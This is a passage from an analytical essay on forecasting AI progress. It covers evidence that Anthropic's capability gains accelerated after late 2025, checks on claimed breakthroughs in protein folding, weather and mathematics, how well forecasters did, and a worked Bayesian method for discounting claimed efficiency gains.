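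A jump could still account for part of the change. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep also fit the data well. These fits are exploratory, because dprkay had to guess which family some of the anonymous internal models belonged to and chose the lines after seeing the points. But they show that we can't yet tell from the data whether the rate doubled or whether there was a jump and a smaller change in slope.

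METR isn't sure that the old trend, the baseline in this comparison, is right. The estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and METR suggested two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it is. Or Anthropic may tune its models to popular benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case an index built on everyone's results would underrate its recent progress, and the acceleration would be intact.

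Compute is the obvious resource to equalise. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. The public can't verify this, but METR saw the internal figures. Hiring is harder to rule out. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers dprkay counts as quoted in the report, two mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Only faster hiring would help explain a break in the trend, since steady growth in staff was already part of the old trend.

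AECI, like the measures that sped up in 2024, covers mostly tasks with clear answers, so it doesn't show how fast Anthropic is progressing on other work. dprkay also suspects that such indices tend to produce straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models and companies train their models in response to the benchmarks. That would make it harder to distinguish a lasting change of slope from a gradual curve.

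Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August the company said in a public document that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) added that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The agreement is reassuring, but all of these numbers come from data that Anthropic collected.

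### How much help from AI a doubling requires

METR's best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for this guess. One way to check it is to work out how much AI would have to help researchers for it to be right.

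Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more training compute. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, and Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter about equally, so that making researchers four times as productive only doubles the rate at which they find improvements. These assumptions amount to

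overall speed-up = 1 + w × (√u − 1),

where u is the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' output and w is the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms. Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3 implies that w is between one half and two thirds.

Taken literally, METR's guess means that AI raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7, and other causes raised it the rest of the way to 1.9. Under the formula, u must then be between about 4 and 6. Cotra thinks the required u is now higher, perhaps around 10, because easy improvements run out sooner when research goes faster, and researchers need ever more help to keep up the same pace.

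Direct estimates of u vary widely. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to infer that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Exactly doubling researchers' output would make overall progress only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, far short of METR's estimate, although Kwa's figure is a lower limit.

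Anthropic's staff informally report a much larger benefit, about 12 times, which would be more than enough, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and cited earlier research in which people struggled to answer similar questions accurately. So METR's guess is consistent with the higher estimates of u but not the lower ones, and nobody has measured u well enough to choose between them.

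### A late arrival of reasoning models

In November 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. In this account, the best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024 because OpenAI's models started improving faster, while Anthropic's showed no such change. Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast in late 2025, and that acceleration is visible in the ordinary ECI without internal data.

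OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have sped up once. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, one might expect progress at the frontier to be four times as fast as the original trend. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's acceleration, about a year later, shouldn't also come from the large-scale use of reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

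METR's findings are partly compatible with this. METR believes causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and attributes only the current speed mostly to AI. One Anthropic researcher told METR that a factor other than AI was the most likely explanation, but Anthropic redacted the factor. METR's confidence about compute is also compatible with nostalgebraist's view, because Anthropic could have moved a larger share of its compute into reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster than before.

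The timing complicates this argument. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could already reason at length before answering, in February 2025, about eight months before the break. The argument therefore has to be that Anthropic was late to use reinforcement learning on a large scale, not late to use it at all. That may well be true, but it is hard to check because Anthropic keeps confidential how much compute it uses for each stage of training.

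Anthropic's loss curve is a better test. Reinforcement learning hardly changes the loss, so if it were the only cause, Anthropic's scores would have risen faster while its loss kept falling at the old rate. METR thinks the loss also fell faster in 2026, which suggests that something was improving pretraining as well. This is moderate evidence that the late arrival of reasoning models doesn't fully explain the acceleration. However, the change in the loss isn't very clear, and the larger size of the Mythos models, rather than help from AI, could have caused it.

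The most plausible account combines the two causes. Reinforcement learning may have started the acceleration, and AI assistance may have sustained or increased it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that the acceleration remains even if one doubts AI's role in it. If AI didn't greatly increase the amount of research, each unit of research must have produced more progress than before. Future help from AI would then affect progress more than forecasters had assumed.

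### Google DeepMind as a comparison

If AI assistance were enough to double the pace of progress, other companies that use it heavily should have sped up too. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own progress, according to the news site Decrypt. AI was writing most of its production code, yet its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more investment in its organisation.

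This counts against inferring faster progress from the amount of code that AI writes, as Kwa's calculation partly does. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, whose researchers may have had better models or used them differently. Google DeepMind also chose its own index and wrote its own report, and no outside evaluator played the role that METR did.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, later seemed to contradict this. In an interview published on 29 November and reported by The News International, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two statements can both be true. Improvements become harder to find over time, so a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep its index rising at the same rate. Its progress may also have changed in the weeks between the report and the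 interview. His remark concerns the cause of the gains, and without updated index scores it doesn't establish that they came any faster.

There is good evidence, in both public data and METR's analysis, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen faster since late 2025. A reasonable central estimate is that the rate of improvement doubled, but an increase by a factor of 1.4 is also credible. How much of the speedup is due to AI is much less certain, and most of the evidence that might justify METR's figure of 80% is secret.

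Future scores will only partly help to distinguish the two explanations. If the rate rises again without a matching increase in compute or another change in training methods, the late arrival of reasoning models will look inadequate as an explanation. If the scores continue in a straight line, both explanations will remain possible, because Cotra argues that even a constant rate could require growing help from AI. Anthropic could learn more by randomly assigning some research teams to work for a few months with the models of a year earlier, then comparing how many improvements they and the other teams find. Until then, the most useful disclosures would be how much compute goes to reinforcement learning each quarter and the size of each internal model.

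## Claims that held up and forecasts that were too cautious

Some announced breakthroughs pass every check critics make. Protein-structure prediction is the best early example, because biologists had set up a fair test more than 20 years before an AI company entered it.

### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Working out the shape in a laboratory can take years, so biologists have long wanted to predict it from the amino acid sequence. In the early 1990s several groups seemed to be making rapid progress. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) suggests that some of them may have been "predicting" structures they already knew.

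In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and others started CASP, a protein structure prediction contest held every two years. Laboratories provide the sequences of proteins whose structures they haven't released or, in some cases, haven't finished working out. Teams predict the structures, and assessors score the predictions without knowing who made them.

To calculate the main score, a computer lays the predicted structure over the real one. It finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right position (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), then averages the four percentages. A prediction with 70%, 85%, 95% and 98% scores 87. A score of about 20 is close to random, 50 means the overall shape is right, and above 95 the prediction is as accurate as a laboratory structure. Because the score gives partial credit, it wouldn't make steady progress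 look like a sudden jump, as exact-match scoring can.

Scores for predicting protein structures hardly improved between 2002 and 2016. In 2018 several teams used deep learning, and the best scores on hard proteins rose from around 40 to over 60. DeepMind's AlphaFold won that year, but it made the best prediction for only about a third of the proteins. In 2020, AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4. Even on the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the next-best predictions scored below 60.

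One assessor remarked that the unnamed team had either almost solved the problem or cheated. Lupas and colleagues could test this because they had X-ray data on a receptor protein whose structure they had failed to solve for almost a decade. To interpret the data, they needed a fairly accurate model of the protein to start from. The unnamed team's AlphaFold2 predictions were good enough, and Lupas and colleagues quickly solved the structure. Other teams' predictions had the right overall shape but were wrong in too many details. Cheating couldn't explain this result, because nobody had known the structure beforehand.

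CASP doesn't equalise computing power, so its results alone can't show how much of DeepMind's success came from its method and how much from its resources. But by the 2024 contest, most teams, including most of the successful ones, were using some version of AlphaFold (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*). This is evidence of a real advance, because rivals rarely give up their own methods for one that only looks better.

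The same contest also weakened a smaller claim, that AlphaFold3 is better than AlphaFold2 at predicting how proteins fit together. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found that it was slightly better, but that the difference disappeared when AlphaFold2 generated a very large number of candidate structures. AlphaFold3 did have new abilities, and it comfortably beat every team at predicting how small, drug-like molecules attach to proteins. For RNA, deep learning was still no better than traditional methods in 2024. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that biologists know far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, so the models have less to learn from.

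### Weather and hurricanes

A weather forecast is a prospective test because nobody knows the outcome when the forecast is issued. AI models have done well on this test against very strong physics-based models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs one of the world's best, began issuing daily forecasts from its own AI model in February 2025. It reported that the AI model outperformed the physics-based one on many measures, by up to 20%. The centre had spent decades building the physics-based model, so it had little reason to exaggerate the AI model's advantage.

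The AI model still depends on parts of the physics-based system. It starts from the same estimate of the current weather as the physics-based model, and it was trained on past estimates that physics-based models helped produce. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that the centre's physics-based model was still better at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. An AI model's training data contains few examples of such extremes, if any.

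For hurricanes, the hardest forecast to beat is the official one from the US National Hurricane Center, whose forecasters combine many models with their own judgement. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools. On average, that model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

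In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Michael Lowry (2026) compared the DeepMind model with the official forecasts up to 6 September 2026. The model predicted storm paths better, by up to 30% five days ahead, and predicted storm strength about as well. The comparison is demanding because the official forecasters could use the DeepMind model themselves. But it covers only the few storms in part of one season, so the evidence that the model is better is stronger than the evidence for how much better it is.

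### Tabular data

For years, neural networks did poorly on data in tables, such as a hospital's records with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. The best methods were gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Several studies between 2021 and 2023 concluded that trees were better than neural networks for this kind of data.

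Zabërgja, Kadra and Grabocka (2024), in *Tabular Data*, suspected that the neural networks had been under-tuned in earlier comparisons. One of those studies had tried at most 30 randomly chosen settings per method. Zabërgja and colleagues allowed every method up to 100 rounds of guided tuning, or 23 hours, on each of 68 datasets. After tuning, the best neural networks ranked above both tree methods, but the differences among the top six methods weren't statistically significant, so the trees no longer had a clear lead. Fairly simple networks also did as well as the popular transformers.

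Stronger evidence came in 2025 from TabPFN, a transformer trained in advance on millions of artificial tables that makes predictions for a new table without tuning. Its developers, Noah Hollmann and colleagues, reported in *Nature* that on tables with up to 10,000 rows it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest older methods tuned for four hours. TabArena, a public benchmark from the same year, also found that pretrained models did best on small datasets, while trees remained competitive elsewhere. Some of TabArena's creators had worked on TabPFN, so its findings aren't fully independent confirmation.

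The evidence of progress is stronger for protein and weather prediction than for tabular data because the protein and weather models had to predict results that nobody yet knew. They also beat methods that specialists had refined for decades, and people with no stake in their success came to rely on them. Most of the neural methods that lost their advantage under better comparisons were supported only by their developers' tests.

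### From the Erdős mistake to the Riemann hypothesis

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. GPT-5 had found solutions that other mathematicians had already published, and the website listed the problems as "open" only because Bloom didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. Finding obscure papers is useful, but describing it as solving open problems was a reframing.

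Within a year, AI systems were solving famous open problems. In 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, one of 18 problems that Stephen Smale proposed for the 21st century. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) describes the proof as computer-checked. In November Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) reports that the first version of that proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, was 17.4 million lines long. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it to 76,000.

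Lean would not have prevented the mistake of October 2025, because it checks whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new, and the solutions GPT-5 found were presumably correct. Only a literature search or a question to Bloom would have exposed the mistake. The Riemann hypothesis needed no such search, because mathematicians had been waiting for a proof since 1859. Forecasters should therefore check correctness for every problem and check novelty most carefully for obscure ones.

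Some AI proofs were still wrong in late 2026. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results on 6 October. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and also revised 14 others (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026).

Weil's mistake was evidence about GPT-5 and about how carefully an OpenAI executive checked an announcement, but it was much weaker evidence about future systems. Someone who concluded from it that AI couldn't do original mathematics would soon have been badly wrong. At the recent rate of progress, a year-old failure comes from a model about 14 ECI points below the current best. How careful a company is with its announcements may change more slowly, which is a reason to keep checking them but not to assume that the next one is false.

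### Whether discoveries are coming faster

A few famous proofs don't show that discovery in general has sped up. In its August 2026 study, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR plotted public records of discoveries in several fields and looked for a change of slope around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warned that some mistakes probably remain.

The clearest acceleration was in security vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that an attacker might exploit:

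| Software | Disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 so far | Linked to AI in the 2026 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 27 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 |

These counts depend on effort as well as ability. Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million of AI use for finding and fixing such flaws, and people may also have searched harder by traditional means because they were worried about AI. The records link few of the Firefox and Microsoft flaws to AI, although many finders may not mention using it. The increase was also smaller for the more severe flaws. In the first half of 2026, the number of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited grew by 10% over the previous six months, compared with 45% for all disclosed vulnerabilities. That gap may narrow, because attackers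 often exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure.

Mathematics had probably sped up too, but METR found this harder to measure. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers in July 2026, up from 377 in January. That count includes trivial results as well as important ones, so METR also looked at lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance. AI had helped to solve three of these problems in 2026. Between 2019 and 2025, mathematicians had solved just under two problems a year from one of the lists alone, Ben Green's 100 open problems, so three across several lists is only weak evidence of acceleration.

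METR examined seven measures of optimization, the work of making programs and methods more efficient, and found no clear acceleration in any of them. Competitors in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible have cut the training time about 700-fold since 2019, but the five improvements credited to AI account for only a small part of that. The chess program Stockfish has gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013, and the only change credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster. METR found this puzzling because AI companies often announce that their models have made the companies' software more efficient. Companies may be keeping the best improvements secret, or people may be spending much less on AI for optimization than for security.

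One of the seven measures, the matrix multiplication exponent ω, changed soon afterwards. Between 1990 and 2024, mathematicians lowered its best known value from 2.3755 to 2.3713. OpenAI's result in autumn 2026 lowered it to 2.25, a reduction about 29 times as large as the one over those 34 years. The exponent describes only how the work grows for enormous matrices, so the discovery may not make any real program faster. But anyone who had read METR's finding as a forecast would not have expected so large a reduction so soon.

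### How the forecasters did

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had predicted. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

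The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, roughly 28 years too late. Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that very powerful AI might arrive by 2030, gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

Todd's benchmark forecasts were also too low, although they were higher than most. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Most forecasters expected this to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

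Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so Todd often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underestimated small gains at low scores. Going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can take about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%. On the S-shaped curve behind the ECI, with a slope of 1, those two steps take 0.71 and 0.81 units of capability, while going from 10% to 12% takes only 0.20.

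Most of these forecasts depended on whether the faster trend would continue, so a forecaster who was wrong about that was wrong about nearly everything. The forecasts therefore shouldn't be counted as many independent tests of whether people underestimate AI. Todd's comparison also relies heavily on benchmarks and company revenue. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. Todd's own forecast of revenue for 2026 may turn out too high.

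On 14 January 2026, when the best model's 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, Cotra predicted that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time. Reaching 24 hours would then take only one more doubling in the remaining ten months, so Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours.

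By November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, close to Cotra's original forecast and far below the revised one. This doesn't establish that the original forecast was right, because METR had switched to new, harder tasks by then, and a model might have scored much higher on the old ones. But a single surprising result with a very wide margin of error was still weak grounds for more than quadrupling the forecast.

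### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Naam argues that benchmark forecasts have been far too optimistic about real work. Naam compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart using ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how often AI completes the tasks their own staff give it. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. Naam's extrapolation for the best model available on 1 September is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

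According to The Rundown AI's summary of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the rise may be due to staff learning which tasks to delegate.

It is possible to fit METR's type of curve to these figures, treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints). The results are rough, especially at 80%, which lies well outside the data:

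| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon is close to Naam's 12 minutes and barely grew, which supports Naam's claim that internal progress at that level has been much slower than the extrapolations. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months in METR's latest estimate for its own tasks. The 50% horizon inside OpenAI is about a twelfth of the 27 hours that METR measured for the best public models, a much smaller gap than 33-fold or 133-fold. So the choice of success rate strongly affects both the size of the gap and how fast it seems to be growing.

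The 80% horizon is short because success depends on much more than task length. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. When an AI fails many short tasks because of their type, it reaches an 80% success rate only on extremely short ones. The 80% horizon also falls in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where small differences in ability may produce large differences in horizon.

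Critics object that some of the tasks staff delegate may be impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea behind an experiment is wrong. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an AI has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no AI can reach 80% at any task length. METR's tasks rarely have this problem, because METR mostly measures task length from people's successful attempts. Nobody has published how often OpenAI's researchers would succeed on the same delegated tasks, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to the AI. Human success rates can be surprisingly low, as METR found when software maintainers reviewed human-written code.

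Another objection, which has some support, is that the ECI may be a poor way to extrapolate METR's horizons. Naam's 26.7 hours for September appears to be an 80% horizon, but it is about the same as the 50% horizon METR measured in November. An AI's 80% horizon has to be shorter than its 50% horizon, so the extrapolation was probably too high. ErnestScribbler found errors in METR's human times that could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but they are too small to explain a 33-fold gap on their own.

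Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain much of the difference between the 133-fold and 33-fold gaps, but not the 33-fold gap itself, since only the 133-fold figure compares OpenAI's agents with the best model from any company. Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures, and Naam calls this lack of openness irresponsible.

Even with these corrections, a substantial gap remains. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over the six months to September, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed needed at least one human intervention. A company that wanted agents to do a day's research unsupervised would do better to plan around OpenAI's internal success rates than METR's 27 hours. If its staff could step in when an agent got stuck, the agents would complete more than twice as many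 of these tasks.

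## Turning the checks into a discount

A forecaster who has run all the checks still has to decide how far to move a forecast. Cutting every claim in half would be easy, but it would treat a gain that may not exist like one that exists and shrinks on larger models. Five questions keep these cases apart:

- Is the gain real, so that at least some of it remains in a fair comparison?
- If it is real, how much of it remains?
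- How much of that holds at the scale of commercial models?
- How much carries over to the tasks that the forecast is about?
- Does the gain add to the trend or only continue it?

Whether the gain is real is a matter of probability, p. Comparison, scale and transfer each leave a fraction of the gain, f, s and t. For a claim about efficiency, they combine as

expected gain = p × f × s × t × log₁₀(claimed factor).

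The discount uses a logarithm because efficiency gains multiply. A tenfold gain is one order of magnitude, and two in succession make a hundredfold gain, or two orders of magnitude. Keeping 40% of a tenfold gain on this scale leaves a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5, not 4.

If p is the chance that some gain remains, f has to be the average fraction that remains in the cases where some does. Forecasters can easily discount twice for the same doubt by lowering f because the gain might be zero, even though p already accounts for that possibility.

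The fractions can also be larger than 1, as with the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts that lead at about 6-fold at 10^15 operations of training compute and 28-fold at 10^17. On a logarithmic scale, the larger gain is 1.9 times the smaller, so a forecaster who saw only the small experiment should have used an s of 1.9.

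### Updating on a replication

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a new claim prior odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance of being real. An outside team then tunes the old method as carefully as the new one and tests both. If the gain is real, the team has an 80% chance of finding it. If it isn't, luck or a shared mistake still gives the team a 20% chance of finding one. A positive result is therefore four times likelier if the gain is real, and

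new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 4 = 1.

The claim now has even odds. If the team had found nothing, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, and the odds would have fallen to 1 to 16, a chance of about 6%.

The prior matters as much as the replication. With prior odds of 1 to 1, the same positive result would give odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. Surveys of weak baselines, such as McGreivy and Hakim's, don't provide this prior, because their 79% was the share of unfair comparisons, not the share of false claims.

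Those surveys also covered academic papers in fields where somebody already suspected a problem. Outside testers and paying customers start using a frontier laboratory's new model within days, which makes an empty claim harder to sustain. But laboratories' claims have their own weaknesses, because the laboratories keep training data secret and choose which benchmarks to publish. A better prior would be the share of the same company's earlier claims of the same kind that held up. If there are only a few such claims, a forecaster can try several priors and see whether the conclusion changes.

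### Checks that share data or authors

A second positive replication raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1 only if the two teams could go wrong independently. If the second team reused the first team's code and data, it would probably have gotten the same answer whether or not the gain was real.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the second result copies the first and a 50% chance that it is a fresh test. If the gain is real, both results are positive with probability 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.72. If it isn't, the probability is 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12. Together the two results have a likelihood ratio of 6 instead of 16, so the second result raises the probability that the gain is real from 50% to 60% instead of to 80%.

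Estimates of how fast AI software improves are a real example of how similar figures can measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8 months, Anthropic's chief executive guessed at a rate that implies 6 months, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives one that implies 7½. Epoch AI studied the training of language models, while *The Price of Progress* is based on what it costs to run open ones.

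Other estimates share authors. Gundlach led both *The Price of Progress* and the experiments on LSTMs and transformers, and the team that ran those experiments also produced a third estimate. Ho and colleagues describe their estimate as higher than earlier work but broadly consistent with it, and some of that earlier work also came from Epoch AI. This overlap doesn't make the estimates wrong, but five that agree may provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

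### A tenfold claim worked through

Suppose a company announces a training method that is ten times as efficient as the old one, a gain of one order of magnitude. After the replication above, p is 50%. Suppose also that, measured in orders of magnitude, two-thirds of the gain survives a fair comparison, three-quarters of the remainder holds at commercial scale, and four-fifths of that carries over to useful tasks. If the gain is real, it shrinks from 10-fold to 4.6-fold, then to 3.2-fold, then to 2.5-fold. The fractions multiply to 40%, so the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 orders of magnitude, or about 1.6-fold.

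The forecaster converts the discounted gain into time by dividing it by the background rate, which is the progress made in a normal year. If software efficiency triples every year, that rate is log₁₀(3), or 0.48 orders of magnitude per year. The discounted gain is then equal to five months of progress, while the full claim would be equal to about 25 months. The table changes one input at a time and includes a column for a faster background rate.

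| Case | Expected gain | Months at 3-fold a year | Months at 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example (50% likely, keeps 40%) | 1.6-fold | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Before any replication (20% likely) | 1.2-fold | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| After a failed replication (6% likely) | 1.06-fold | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 80% likely | 2.1-fold | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| Keeps 20% | 1.3-fold | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Keeps 80% | 2.5-fold | 10.1 | 4.8 |
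| Claim taken at face value | 10-fold | 25 | 12 |

Doubling the probability or the fraction kept doubles the answer, so a forecaster should spend the most effort on the least certain input, which is often the background rate.

### Choosing the background rate

The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which estimated that required compute halves every 8 months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly factors of 5.3 down to 1.8. That estimate covered only pretraining. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes later stages of training and gives a newer best guess of about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The 1.6-fold gain in the example equals 8 months of progress at the 2-fold rate and 1.4 months at the 50-fold rate.

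The interval is wide because the data are poor. Companies rarely disclose training compute, and benchmarks don't stay useful long enough to show a long trend. Many estimates also assume that all companies have equally good software at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than one published estimate. Published rates range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

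Some of the spread comes from different definitions. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that algorithms alone improve about 1.6-fold a year, with data and model size fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures the yearly fall in the least compute any model has needed to reach a given capability level. A 1.6-fold gain is a full year of progress by the first definition, but about six weeks by the second if the 60× rate is right.

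The right rate depends on what is being forecast. Someone asking whether a new optimizer is impressive can compare it with other improvements in algorithms. Someone forecasting the ability of the best models needs the rate for all software, combined with growth in training compute. If compute grew fourfold a year (an invented figure) while software improved tenfold, the 1.6-fold gain would be worth only a month and a half of total progress.

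Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress also affects much larger questions, such as whether AI research could keep accelerating by itself with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found that it did so in 49% of simulations. The share was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

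### Gains that the trend already includes

Five months is the size of the gain, but the forecast may not need to move by five months. Suppose software normally improves tenfold a year because researchers find five methods that are each worth 0.2 orders of magnitude. The new method is probably one of this year's five. Adding it on top of the trend would count it twice. The forecast should change only by

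change = expected total for the year − total that the trend assumes.

If the forecaster now expects all of this year's methods to add up to 1.1 orders of magnitude instead of 1, the extra 0.1 equals a little over a month of progress at the tenfold yearly rate.

A model can do things that no earlier model could and still be unsurprising. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, and the tasks were too few and too easy to measure the upper limit of its abilities. METR still judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. As with GPT-5, this was a reason to be more confident in the trend, but not to shorten a timeline.

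Methods whose benefit grows with compute cause a less obvious kind of double counting. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gains they measured, on a logarithmic scale, to one such method, the transformer. If most software progress is of this kind, a forecast that extends compute growth and software growth separately partly counts compute twice. It will also be too optimistic if spending on compute slows, because growth in both would slow.

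A gain above the trend may be temporary. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview, considers whether Anthropic used more compute than its own trend would suggest. If so, progress might slow in later models as compute returned to trend. The forecaster should then add the jump once and keep the slope of the trend unchanged.

It helps to ask whether a claim supports a scenario in which the trend continues or one in which something breaks it. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* says that most of the remaining paths to full automation of AI research before 2028 involved a fairly large, trend-breaking breakthrough. On that view, steady progress during 2025 was evidence against a very early date, because time had passed without such a breakthrough.

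### What to believe and when to act

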